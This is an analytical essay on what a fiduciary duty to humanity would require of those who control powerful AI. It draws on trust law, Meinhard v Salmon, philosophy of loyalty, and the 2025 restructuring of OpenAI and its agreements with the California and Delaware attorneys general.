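# What loyalty to humanity could mean for those who control powerful AI

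## What a fiduciary owes and who can enforce it

OpenAI's charter says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is a person or body with discretionary power over another's interests who must use that power for the other's benefit or for a set purpose. The usual examples are trustees, guardians and company directors. The people they serve, called beneficiaries, are usually few enough to list. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also describe benefit to humanity as their aim, but of the three mission statements compared in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), only OpenAI's mentions a fiduciary duty.

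The term may not have its legal meaning there. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it "hard to see" how a duty so broad can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all." Before agreeing, a lawyer would want to know what OpenAI would owe if the term had its ordinary legal meaning, and who could enforce the duty. Both are easiest to see in a small family trust.

### One small trust

Suppose Nora owns a building with six apartments. She transfers it to her friend Paul, with written instructions to pay the rent to her son Daniel for as long as Daniel lives and then to hand the building to Daniel's children, including any born later. Nora is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust and writes its terms. Paul is the trustee, Daniel and his children are the beneficiaries, and the building is the trust property. Paul can sign leases, hire contractors and sell the building, as an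 owner could, but he may not use the building or its rent for his own benefit.

Each American state has its own trust law. The rules below follow the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws recommended to all the states. Under it, Paul has no duty to act until he accepts the role. Nora can loosen most of his duties in the trust's terms, for instance by letting him rent one of the apartments himself. But she cannot release him from the duty to act in good faith, for the trust's purposes and for the beneficiaries' benefit, or excuse in advance a breach that he commits in bad faith or with reckless indifference.

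### Loyalty

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the beneficiary or purpose. In practice it comes down to a rule against conflicts of interest and a rule against unauthorized profits.

The no-conflict rule stops Paul from dealing with the trust on his own account. If he buys the building himself, Daniel can ask a court to undo the sale, even if Paul acted honestly and paid a fair price. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule, because once Daniel proves the self-dealing, the court asks nothing more. A sale to Paul's sister raises only a presumption of conflict, which Paul can rebut by showing, for example, that a stranger would have got the same terms. A deal also stands if the trust's terms permit it, a court approves it or the beneficiary consents. The rule's strictness makes sense because Paul knows what the building might have fetched and why he wanted it, while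 Daniel would have to reconstruct both.

Under the no-profit rule, Paul must hand over any gain he makes from running the trust, apart from his pay, even if he broke no duty in making it. If a roofing firm gives him a commission for giving it the trust's business, the money must go to the trust.

The most famous American statement of the duty comes from a lawsuit between two businessmen. In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease on the Hotel Bristol in New York. Morton Meinhard put up half the money to convert and run it, in return for 40 percent of the net profits for five years and half after that. Salmon alone managed the building. In January 1922, less than four months before the lease ended, the site's owner proposed leasing Salmon a larger tract, where a new $3 million building would eventually replace the old ones. Salmon took the new lease, which could last up to eighty years,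 through a company he controlled. Meinhard learned of it after the signing and sued.

Meinhard won. In *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals wrote that a fiduciary must show "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", punctilio meaning strict exactness in conduct. He did not find that Salmon had intended to defraud anyone, and thought Salmon had very likely acted in good faith. Salmon was still at fault for not telling Meinhard about the offer of a new lease, even though Meinhard might have lost a fair competition for it. The offer had come to Salmon because he ran the building, and his duty to disclose it was heavier because he ran it alone and only he could tell Meinhard. The court gave Meinhard a half interest in the new lease or, if Salmon preferred, half the shares in the company less one, so that Salmon kept control but gave up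 nearly half the gain.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, accepted a rigid rule for trustees but thought that in looser relationships a court should ask whether the person had dealt fairly. According to *The Story of Meinhard v. Salmon*, Cardozo's opinion still defined American thinking about fiduciary duty eight decades later. It has less influence on actual business disputes. Mary-Hunter Morris argues that business law, led by Delaware's, has gradually eroded the duty in favor of the terms parties write into their contracts. OpenAI is a Delaware company, so a court would probably hold its directors to a milder standard than Cardozo's.

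### Care, accounting and impartiality

The duty of care requires a fiduciary to be informed, prudent and attentive when using the power. Paul must manage the building as a prudent person would, given what the trust is for, and if Nora chose him because he said he was an engineer, he must use an engineer's skill. If he forgets to renew the fire insurance, he breaches the duty of care but not the duty of loyalty, because he gains nothing by forgetting. The duty of care doesn't require good results, so if rents fall across the city and Paul has managed sensibly, he isn't liable for the loss.

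The duty to account requires a fiduciary to keep records, disclose what he did with the power or property, and make good any shortfall. Paul must keep the trust's money apart from his own, answer reasonable requests for information, and send Daniel a report at least once a year that covers receipts, payments, assets and Paul's own fee. He breaches the duty if he pays the rent into his personal account and sends no report, even if every dollar is still there. The commissioners also wanted the trust's ownership to appear, where feasible, in the records of an outsider such as a bank, because they thought a trustee's own books left too much room for mistake and misappropriation. They required trustees to provide information because beneficiaries need it to enforce their rights. A trustee who fails to account may therefore be hiding a breach of some other duty without anyone being able to tell.

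The duty of impartiality requires a trustee to give due regard to each beneficiary, present or future. Suppose Paul skips all repairs for twenty years, so that Daniel gets larger monthly checks but his children inherit a building in serious disrepair. Paul has taken nothing for himself, but he has run the trust for one beneficiary at the expense of the rest, so the commissioners treat impartiality as an aspect of loyalty. Impartiality does not require equal treatment, and Nora could have told Paul to favor Daniel. If she left no such instruction, Paul has to work out what is equitable from the purposes of the trust, and reasonable trustees could differ about how much to spend on the roof.

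### Remedies, and who asks for them

When a trustee commits or threatens a breach of trust, a court can forbid a planned act by injunction, remove the trustee, or order the trustee to surrender any profits gained. It can order compensation to put the trust back where it would have been without the breach. It can also order an account, cut the trustee's pay or undo a transaction. *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 1001* enacts the model statute's list almost word for word.

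A trustee owes either surrender of profits or compensation, whichever is larger, not the sum of the two. Suppose Paul takes a secret $10,000 commission from a roofer who overcharged the trust by $4,000. Paul owes $10,000. If the roofer had overcharged by $15,000, Paul would owe $15,000. If the roofer's price was fair, so that the trust lost nothing, Paul still owes the $10,000.

Courts do not look for breaches themselves. Under California's *Probate Code section 16420*, "a beneficiary or cotrustee" may start the case; for a charitable trust, which serves a public purpose, the state attorney general usually can. The right to bring a particular claim is called standing. It is of little use without information, and the information needed depends on the remedy. To get an injunction, someone must learn of Paul's plan before he carries it out. A court will want evidence of a serious breach before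 it removes him. To recover the commission, someone must discover that the roofer paid it. Calculating compensation requires records that show what the building would otherwise have earned.

Daniel's children are badly placed on every count. A parent would normally speak for them, but if the complaint is about neglected repairs, their father has been gaining from the neglect, and a court may have to appoint someone else. Some of the children may not have been born yet. Even Meinhard, an adult with a written agreement and half the money in the venture, learned of the new lease only after it was in force. He could then afford a long lawsuit, because both he and Salmon had grown rich from the Bristol. One of them hired a former presidential candidate to argue the case, as *The Story of Meinhard v. Salmon* recounts.

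### Five questions

Five questions test any claim to be a fiduciary, whether the claimant is Paul, a company or a government.

1. Whom or what does the fiduciary serve? Paul serves Daniel and Daniel's children. A charity's trustees have no such list of people and owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose, and the law also allows some purpose trusts, which have no named beneficiaries and no charitable aim.
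2. Which conflicts of interest does the duty forbid? Paul may not buy the building, take commissions or compete with the trust, unless Nora's terms, a court or the beneficiaries allow it.
3. Who receives an account? Daniel does, every year, and so may his children if they ask.
4. Who can go to court? The beneficiaries can, or someone who represents them.
5. What can the court order? It can stop Paul, replace him, and make him pay.

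OpenAI's sentence identifies whom the company serves. In the charter, OpenAI also promises to "minimize" certain conflicts of interest, which is much weaker than a rule that lets the beneficiary undo a deal made under such a conflict. The charter has no clause on accounts, lawsuits or court orders.

### The people who control powerful AI

AI controllers are the people and bodies who decide how to train, release and use the most capable AI systems. At present they are mainly the boards and executives of a few companies with different legal forms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and now operates through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation,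 but has a separate trust as well. Lévesque argues that these differences have mattered little, because all three companies choose money when it conflicts with their mission.

Seth Davis's *The Private Law State* describes fiduciary law as demanding loyalty and care from "those entrusted with discretionary authority over another's interests." AI controllers plainly have that discretion. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, warned that "a small handful of companies" could come to hold power and wrote that AI labs should not be the only ones making key decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), which Altman co-wrote, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. A company that can help set that limit has power over the vital interests of people who have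 never dealt with it. Those people are also in roughly Meinhard's position, since they depend on whoever is in control to tell them what is going on.

The word "entrusted" is harder to apply to OpenAI, because no settlor handed it humanity's affairs or wrote the terms for managing them. OpenAI wrote its own charter and so chose which conflicts to rule out, a choice that Nora makes in a family trust. As Latsonas points out, its founders did dedicate the original nonprofit's property to a charitable purpose, but that legal commitment covers the property, not everything that AI may do to people's lives. A defender of the charter could reply that courts look past formalities, since Cardozo treated Salmon as a fiduciary even though the Bristol lease was in Salmon's name alone. But Meinhard had paid his half and agreed in writing to leave the management to Salmon, and most of humanity has made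 no such agreement with OpenAI.

Davis found a further difficulty in attempts to apply private-law duties to states. The private rules fit public power worse the more closely they are copied, but a looser version of the underlying idea settles fewer questions. AI companies raise the same problem. If Paul's rules applied unchanged to OpenAI, with all of humanity in Daniel's place, anyone alive could ask a court to undo a contract between OpenAI and a firm in which one of its directors held a large stake. If loyalty to humanity requires only a sincere wish to benefit people, OpenAI could be equally loyal whether it released a powerful model or withheld it.

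## Whether anyone can be loyal to all of humanity

Some philosophers would object to OpenAI's sentence because loyalty, as most people use the word, means taking someone's side. A loyal friend picks you up at two in the morning when your car has broken down, but wouldn't do that for just anyone. A company on the side of all eight billion people has nobody to side against. Its loyalty therefore looks either empty or no different from impartial morality, in which everyone's interests count and nobody has favorites.

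### Loyalty as taking sides

The philosopher Simon Keller makes the objection precise in *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007). He defines loyalty as taking something's side from a partly emotional motive that "makes essential reference to a special relationship" with it, as quoted in John Kleinig's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the chapter *Josiah Royce and the ethics of loyalty*, Keller describes a rival outlook that he calls universalist morality. Universalists value individuals for what they are in themselves, whatever their community, place or time, and think that people should ideally make many of their most important decisions from a detached standpoint. A promise to benefit all of humanity fits universalist morality much better than it fits Keller's definition of loyalty.

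Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar distinction in *Is Patriotism a Virtue* (1984). Only the French can be patriotic about France, he wrote, but anyone can take up the cause of civilization. Politicians who urge support for the United States because it champions freedom give a reason that applies equally to a Brazilian, so their real attachment is to an ideal. By that test, loyalty to humanity is an ideal too, since every human has the same reason to adopt it.

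Andrew Oldenquist rejected the contrast between loyalty and impartial morality. In "Loyalties" (1982), quoted by Kleinig in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, he held that "all morality is tribal morality". He thought people apply impartial rules only within communities already defined by their wider and narrower loyalties. If he is right, loyalty to humanity can't collapse into a separate impartial morality, because there isn't one. It would be loyalty to a very large tribe whose members are treated equally. Kleinig thinks Oldenquist did little to show that the tribal comes first, except perhaps in the order in which people develop. But he agrees that the whole human race can in theory be an object of loyalty. His example is from *Frankenstein*, where Victor Frankenstein sides with humanity against a being he made, deciding not to make it a companion because that would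 put the human race at risk.

Loyalty to everyone settles fewer questions than loyalty to a small group, though. In *Loyalties, and why loyalty should be ignored*, Ewin (1993) pointed out that a university education is worth a large sacrifice to him if the student is his son, but probably not if the student is a stranger. "Loyalty determines what goes into the sums", he wrote, so nobody can use the sums to judge whether the loyalty is a good one. An AI controller who was loyal to humanity would count everyone's interests, including those of people in poor countries and people born next century, but would still have to decide how to add those interests up.

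Josiah Royce tried to build a universal principle out of partial loyalties. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty*, Royce (1908) defined loyalty as the "willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause." Robbers can be as devoted to their gang as nurses are to their patients, so he needed a way to choose among causes. He proposed "loyalty to loyalty," which meant choosing and serving a cause in a way that increases the loyalty in the world. This principle rules out the robbers, who live by wrecking the families and businesses to which other people are loyal, but not the nurses, whose devotion takes nothing from anyone else's attachments.

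Royce's principle would give AI controllers a more definite instruction than "benefit people". It would count against even a well-meant takeover that left everyone comfortable but with nothing to do for anyone else. But any person can apply the principle to any cause, so it works as a universal standard for judging loyalties and does not show how to be loyal to everyone. It also measures only loyalty, so a product that ruined people's health but left their attachments intact would pass.

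### What loyalty to everyone would forbid

George Fletcher, a legal theorist, held that loyalty always involves three parties. A is loyal to B if A would refuse to follow a competitor, C, who "appears and beckons". If B is humanity, there seems to be no C. Kleinig replies that the temptation to be disloyal often comes from the loyal person's own interests, as when someone would rather stay in bed than help a friend. Fiduciary law also treats putting one's own interests first as disloyalty. In Meinhard v. Salmon, Salmon wronged his business partner Meinhard by keeping an opportunity for himself, and no rival of Meinhard's was involved.

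An AI controller has many temptations to favor some people over humanity as a whole. Its directors may want to get rich, its investors want returns, its home government may want the best model for its own army, and a faction inside the company may want to run things. All these people are part of humanity, so a controller loyal to humanity could not ignore their interests, but it could refuse to give them extra weight for being close at hand. A board would fail to do this if it brought a release forward by three months because a funding round was due, while everyone else bore the added risk.

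This duty is stricter than impartial morality in one respect. Someone who counted everyone's interests equally might see nothing wrong with the roofer's secret commission to Paul if the trust lost nothing by it, but the duty still requires Paul to hand over the money. Under the same rule, an AI company's director could not keep a private profit by showing that the world was no worse off. Loyalty to humanity therefore adds something to impartial morality, mostly limits on what insiders may take.

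Larry Ribstein, a scholar of business law, observed that the ban on self-dealing does not depend on whom the fiduciary serves. That makes the ban easy to extend to humanity, but it cannot help a board whose members have nothing to gain choose between helping one group and helping another.

R. M. Hare raised a more practical worry. If mothers cared equally for all the world's children, he wrote, "the dilution of the responsibility would weaken it out of existence." The comparison is imperfect, because a mother's time is limited, whereas a company that makes one model safer does so for all its users at once. Dilution may do more damage by giving the people who are owed loyalty less reason to check that they receive it. Meinhard had half a hotel at stake and good reason to watch Salmon, but few people have enough at stake in any single decision by an AI company to spend years investigating it.

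### When the beneficiaries conflict

Suppose a company has built a model that gives cheap and reliable medical and legal advice, but also makes it much easier for criminals to empty people's savings accounts. The directors have no personal stake in whether to release it. They also know, as no real board would, exactly what will happen if they do: 4 billion people will gain the equivalent of five good days each, and 4 million others will lose the equivalent of ten good years each, or 3,650 days. What would a board loyal to humanity do?

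It might aim at the greatest total benefit. The gains of 20 billion days exceed the losses of 14.6 billion by 5.4 billion, so by that standard the board should release the model.

It might instead insist that no one end up worse off, and then it must withhold the model unless someone compensates the victims. Full compensation would take 3.65 days from each of the 4 billion winners, leaving each with 1.35 of their five days. But someone would have to collect and distribute it, and if the criminals killed people instead of robbing them, no compensation would be enough.

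Or the board might ask whether it could justify the release to each person. This is T. M. Scanlon's test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, and small complaints do not add up to a large one. Scanlon imagines a technician who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, but Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. In the same way, a person who stands to lose ten years has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would miss out on five days. The board should therefore withhold the model, even if twice as many people stood to gain from it.

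Here Scanlon's test and the rule that no one may end up worse off give the same answer, but they can conflict. Suppose another model's release would take one day from each of 4 million people and cure 1,000 people of a fatal disease, giving each of them forty more years. Nobody could reasonably reject the release to keep a single day when someone else would gain forty years, so the board could justify it to everyone. The total also favors release, with 14.6 million days gained and 4 million lost. But the release would break the rule, because 4 million people would end up slightly worse off.

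| What the board aims at | 4 billion gain five days, 4 million lose ten years | The same, with full compensation | 1,000 gain forty years, 4 million lose one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Release | Release | Release |
| No one worse off | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
| Justifiable to each person | Withhold | Release | Release |

Uncertainty complicates Scanlon's test further. Suppose nobody can tell in advance whom the criminals will rob. Each person faces a risk of about one in a thousand of losing ten years, so the expected loss is roughly 3.65 days, against a gain of nearly five. Everyone might sensibly accept that gamble. Johann Frick, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), argues that a policy's justification should rest on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. His opponents answer that 4 million people are certain to lose ten years, and that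 their loss is no smaller because the board doesn't know who they are.

Trust law helps only a little. *Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold, 2015) discusses Evan Fox-Decent's view that when a fiduciary's beneficiaries conflict, loyalty turns into duties of fairness and reasonableness. A board that never asked who would lose from the release would breach those duties. Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob go further and hold that loyalty itself lies in how a fiduciary deliberates. But a board could ask who would lose, deliberate conscientiously and still defend either decision. Paul can at least look up what Nora wanted, but nobody has told AI controllers which row of the table humanity would choose, and good will is not enough to settle it. Royce remarked in 1908 that "unquestionably sincere lovers of humanity" were attacking property rights and family ties, to which many other people were just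 as sincerely attached.

### People who do not exist yet

The unborn raise a stranger difficulty. Suppose that Paul skips the repairs and sends Daniel larger checks. With the extra money Daniel moves to Chicago, marries a woman he meets there and has a daughter, Rosa. Rosa later inherits the building, whose roof is collapsing, and complains that Paul wronged her. Paul could answer that if he had made the repairs, Daniel would have stayed in New York and had different children, so Rosa would never have existed.

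1. Which child a couple has depends on which egg and sperm meet. Conception even a month later would almost certainly have produced someone else.
2. Rosa exists only because Daniel moved to Chicago, and he moved because of the neglect.
3. Rosa's life is well worth living, bad roof and all.
4. The neglect therefore did not leave Rosa worse off than she would otherwise have been, since otherwise she would not have been anyone.
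5. An act wrongs a person only if it leaves that person worse off.
6. So Paul did not wrong Rosa.

He also did not wrong the children Daniel would have had in New York, because they never existed. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and showed that it applies to whole populations. If a country depletes its resources, its people may live well for two centuries and their descendants much worse. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. Parfit asked his readers how many of them would have been born if no one had invented railways and cars. A technology that changed where billions of people work and when they marry would have the same effect. A careless AI controller could tell the inhabitants of a damaged world in 2300 that they owed it their lives, but this would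 not be true of the 4 million robbery victims, who were alive before the release.

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that such choices are not wrong, which would leave a fiduciary free to neglect the distant future. Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. On his view, if the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who do live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle explains what is wrong with the neglect, but Rosa still has no complaint of her own, so the principle cannot directly support a duty owed to beneficiaries.

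Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman deny that harm always involves a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. They think causing someone chronic pain harms her even if she would not otherwise have existed. Rosa could use this argument if the roof fell on her, but it helps her less if she simply inherits less than a different child would have. The argument also implies that even a careful trustee harms almost everyone her choices help bring into existence, because almost every life contains some pain.

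The reply that best suits a fiduciary is to reject step 5. Rahul Kumar argues that we can wrong people by failing to treat them as we owe it to them to do, even if they end up no worse off. Trust law already works this way, since Daniel can object to Paul's self-dealing even when it cost the trust nothing. Paul owed due regard to whoever turned out to be Daniel's children, so he owed it to Rosa. To set the remedy, a court would compare the building as it is with the building in good repair, without asking what Rosa's life would have been like if Daniel had stayed in New York.

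This works because Nora set aside a particular building and said who should get it, so a court can measure any shortfall and identify the class of people who are owed it. Humanity has no agreed inheritance of that kind, though an oil fund or a lake comes closer to one than "the benefits of AI" does.

Extinction is a harder case still, because if AI killed everyone, its makers would have wronged the people then alive, but there would be no later person like Rosa to whom they had failed to give due regard. If AI controllers have a duty to let humanity continue, beyond what they owe to people who will actually live, they can't owe that duty to particular persons.

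### Serving a purpose instead of people

Fiduciary law has duties like that. The law professors Paul Miller and Andrew Gold argue that most writers on the subject have overlooked them by assuming that every fiduciary serves somebody. Some fiduciaries, such as lawyers and parents, do have what Miller and Gold call a service mandate, which can't exist without someone to serve. As a trustee, Paul has a service mandate too, and a trust like his is invalid without ascertainable beneficiaries. A settlor who left property in private trust for "humanity", meaning all the people in it, would probably fail to create a valid trust, because the class is indefinite and a court needs identifiable people for whose benefit it can enforce the trust.

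Other fiduciaries have what Miller and Gold call a governance mandate, which requires them to advance an abstract purpose. Their clearest example in private law is the charitable purpose trust. If someone sets up a trust to promote family literacy, many people will probably learn to read, but none of them has a right to lessons, and the trustees owe their loyalty to literacy. Such a trust can outlive everyone alive when it was founded. It fails when its purpose can no longer be carried out, as happened to a nineteenth-century trust for old horses retired from pulling fire wagons and streetcars. A court may then redirect the property to a similar charitable purpose.

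Miller and Gold's main public example is the corporation that a government creates to do a particular job, such as insuring bank deposits. The public benefits, but only in the sense that "everyone in general, but no one in particular" can expect to benefit. They also find governance mandates in business. Time's board put great weight on the company's journalistic integrity when it turned down Paramount's offer in favor of a merger with Warner, and Miller and Gold suggest that the directors may really have thought they were obliged to protect it. A public benefit corporation is a hybrid in their scheme, because its directors serve stockholders as well as a public purpose.

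Lawyers usually use "purpose trust" to mean a trust for a non-charitable purpose. Courts long distrusted these trusts, except for a few kinds such as those for pets or graves, because nobody could sue the trustee. The *Uniform Trust Code* lets the person creating the trust, or a court, appoint someone to enforce it, but suggests a limit of 21 years. Some states allow much longer. Anthropic chose a purpose trust for its own trust.

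If "humanity" means a purpose, several of the earlier difficulties become less serious. The objection that loyalty must be partial is much weaker, since a trustee can be devoted to literacy without taking anyone's side. The rules against conflicts apply almost unchanged. A fiduciary with a governance mandate must avoid personal interests that might undermine her pursuit of the purpose, and must not take on a second mandate that conflicts with the first. The non-identity problem also matters less. Congress created the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation partly to conserve wildlife "for present and future generations of Americans", and directors who let a species die out would fail in that purpose whoever those Americans turned out to be. The same is true of a company whose purpose is to prevent human extinction.

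The conflict among beneficiaries becomes an argument about what the purpose is, and each row of the table could serve as that purpose. Miller and Gold accept that the law requires a purpose to be "tolerably clear", and "benefit all of humanity" barely meets that standard. "Let no government or company use our models to seize power" is much clearer, and someone could check whether it was being followed, but it covers only a small part of what an AI company does to people.

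The robbery victims may also be worse off after the change. Under a service mandate, the duty of impartiality would entitle each of them to due regard. Miller and Gold think this kind of fairness does not transfer easily to purposes, because it would be odd to speak of treating one purpose fairly relative to another. They propose that a fiduciary should deal honestly with all of her purposes and not knowingly sacrifice one by disregarding it. That would help the victims only if protecting people like them were one of those purposes.

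Miller and Gold insist that a fiduciary with a governance mandate must still account for what she does. Her duties are "standalone", meaning she owes them to nobody in particular. Attorneys general, regulators or fellow trustees may enforce them because of the office they hold. This has advantages for humanity, which could never sue as a body. An official with staff and subpoena power is also likely to learn more than a robbery victim in Lagos could.

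Ethan Leib, David Ponet and Michael Serota reject this kind of move in the case of judges. They argue that a judge is not a trustee of the common law, because fiduciary duties exist for relationships of power and vulnerability, and a body of law cannot be vulnerable to a judge in the way that citizens are. Their objection applies more strongly to AI controllers than to a literacy charity. People who can't read were not in the charity's power before it existed, whereas an AI company's power over strangers is the reason for wanting it to have duties. A duty to a purpose would give the company an aim, but no beneficiary who could ask for its records.

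Whether treating humanity as a purpose solves the problem therefore depends on who enforces that purpose. For an American charity, the enforcer is usually a state attorney general, who answers to the voters of one state. It also depends on who sets the purpose. Miller and Gold say that people who dislike a government corporation's aims should complain to the government that set them. By the same reasoning, people who dislike the aims in OpenAI's charter should complain to OpenAI, which set them itself.

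## OpenAI's written duty to humanity

OpenAI chose its own aims, but it wrote some of them into documents that a state can enforce. It began as a Delaware charity with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise the charity's directors. The charter, with its "primary fiduciary duty," is a statement of principles on OpenAI's website and had little legal force of its own, so OpenAI's legal duty to humanity depends mostly on other documents.

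### From a charity to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders wrote in its December 2015 certificate of incorporation that the nonprofit's purpose was to fund AI research and technology that would "benefit the public." They irrevocably dedicated its property to that purpose and declared that the nonprofit was "not organized for the private gain of any person." A year later, as Lévesque notes, OpenAI's application for tax exemption described its goal as advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole." OpenAI later amended the certificate to state its present mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

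OpenAI published the charter in April 2018. Besides the sentence on fiduciary duty, it contains a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. Keeping that promise would mean giving up the biggest business opportunity OpenAI had, which is more than Cardozo required of Salmon. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and no rival has a right to the help.

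In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most a hundred times their stake, and the nonprofit would own whatever was left over. Under the operating agreement, the subsidiary's duty to the mission and the charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." OpenAI also announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The voting ban was a real no-conflict rule because it kept directors with a financial interest out of the decision.

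In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that unusual corporate structures are a weak defense against a gradual slide toward profit-seeking, because a board depends on the company's investors and employees.

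OpenAI next proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI revised the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the Foundation controls through a special class of shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors hold the rest.

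OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits. Under the old arrangement, once all the investors had reached their caps, any further profit would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a share of about 26% instead. It also holds a warrant that will give it extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI said that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, replied that removing the cap could move extraordinary wealth from the public to investors.

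OpenAI's earlier tax filings described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity." Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the filing for 2024 reduced this to a single sentence without "safely", and Gioino (2026) reported fears that the company would put less weight on safety. The change matters less than it seems to, because the charter's statement of the mission never included the word, and the wording that binds the nonprofit is in its certificate, which the attorneys general required it to keep.

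### What the directors of a PBC owe

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must instead balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, but the statute does not specify how to weigh them. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

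That test is lenient. A board might rush out a release because a funding round is due. If its members read the safety assessment, had no personal conflict of interest and decided that the money mattered more, they have probably done what the statute requires.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. If 26 percent of OpenAI was worth $130 billion in October 2025, 2 percent was worth $10 billion. In a publicly listed company, stockholders need only 2 percent of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would make it far easier for investors to sue.

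It would not help anyone else. Under the statute, a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. If a criminal used OpenAI's model to steal someone's savings, the victim might have a claim under some other law, but she couldn't sue over the board's failure to weigh her interests. It is as if the bank that financed Paul's building could enforce Nora's trust but Daniel could not. Not For Private Gain found no reported case, in more than a decade, in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public purpose.

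The Foundation owns enough stock to sue, and it can replace the company's directors. But the coalition pointed out that replacing them might not help, because under the default rules the new directors would owe the same balancing duty and might feel bound to make the same decision. To put the mission first, OpenAI had to change the duty, which a Delaware company can do in its certificate.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

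The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI change its written duty to humanity, but only for some decisions. The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced similar conditions the next day.

On "safety and security issues," OpenAI Group's directors must now consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ..." This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so on these issues it replaces the balancing of interests that the statute otherwise requires.

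The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give it an effective right of approval. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The Foundation had a year to find at least one more director who would not also sit on the company's board.

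The company also agreed to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission." Its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. It may still give up its special shares, and with them its control, after giving that notice. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

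In the memorandum, OpenAI also accepts that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its "public beneficiaries," in accordance with Delaware law. No other binding text comes as close to the charter's sentence. However, the beneficiaries cannot enforce those duties themselves. Delaware's position is that its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." On that view, Attorney General Kathy Jennings, elected by the voters of a state with about a million people, was negotiating on behalf of all eight billion people in the world. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed on behalf of the people of California, and the first term in his memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters there, which has no clear benefit for people in other countries.

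### Why the safety rule resembles a trustee's duty

Most of these terms give someone a power or some information. The safety rule instead limits the reasons directors may act on, which makes it the closest thing in OpenAI's documents to a strict duty of loyalty. Paul may not weigh a large gain to himself against a small loss to Daniel, because his own gain isn't supposed to count. Likewise, OpenAI's directors may not give investors' returns any weight in a safety decision. A board that rushed a release to help a funding round would break the rule, even if the added risk was slight and the sum enormous.

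Paul's duty is easier to enforce, though, because a court only has to find that he bought the building. Someone who accused OpenAI's directors of breaking the safety rule would have to show what they had considered, and a well-advised board's minutes would mention the mission often. The 2019 voting rule avoided this problem by excluding directors with a stake.

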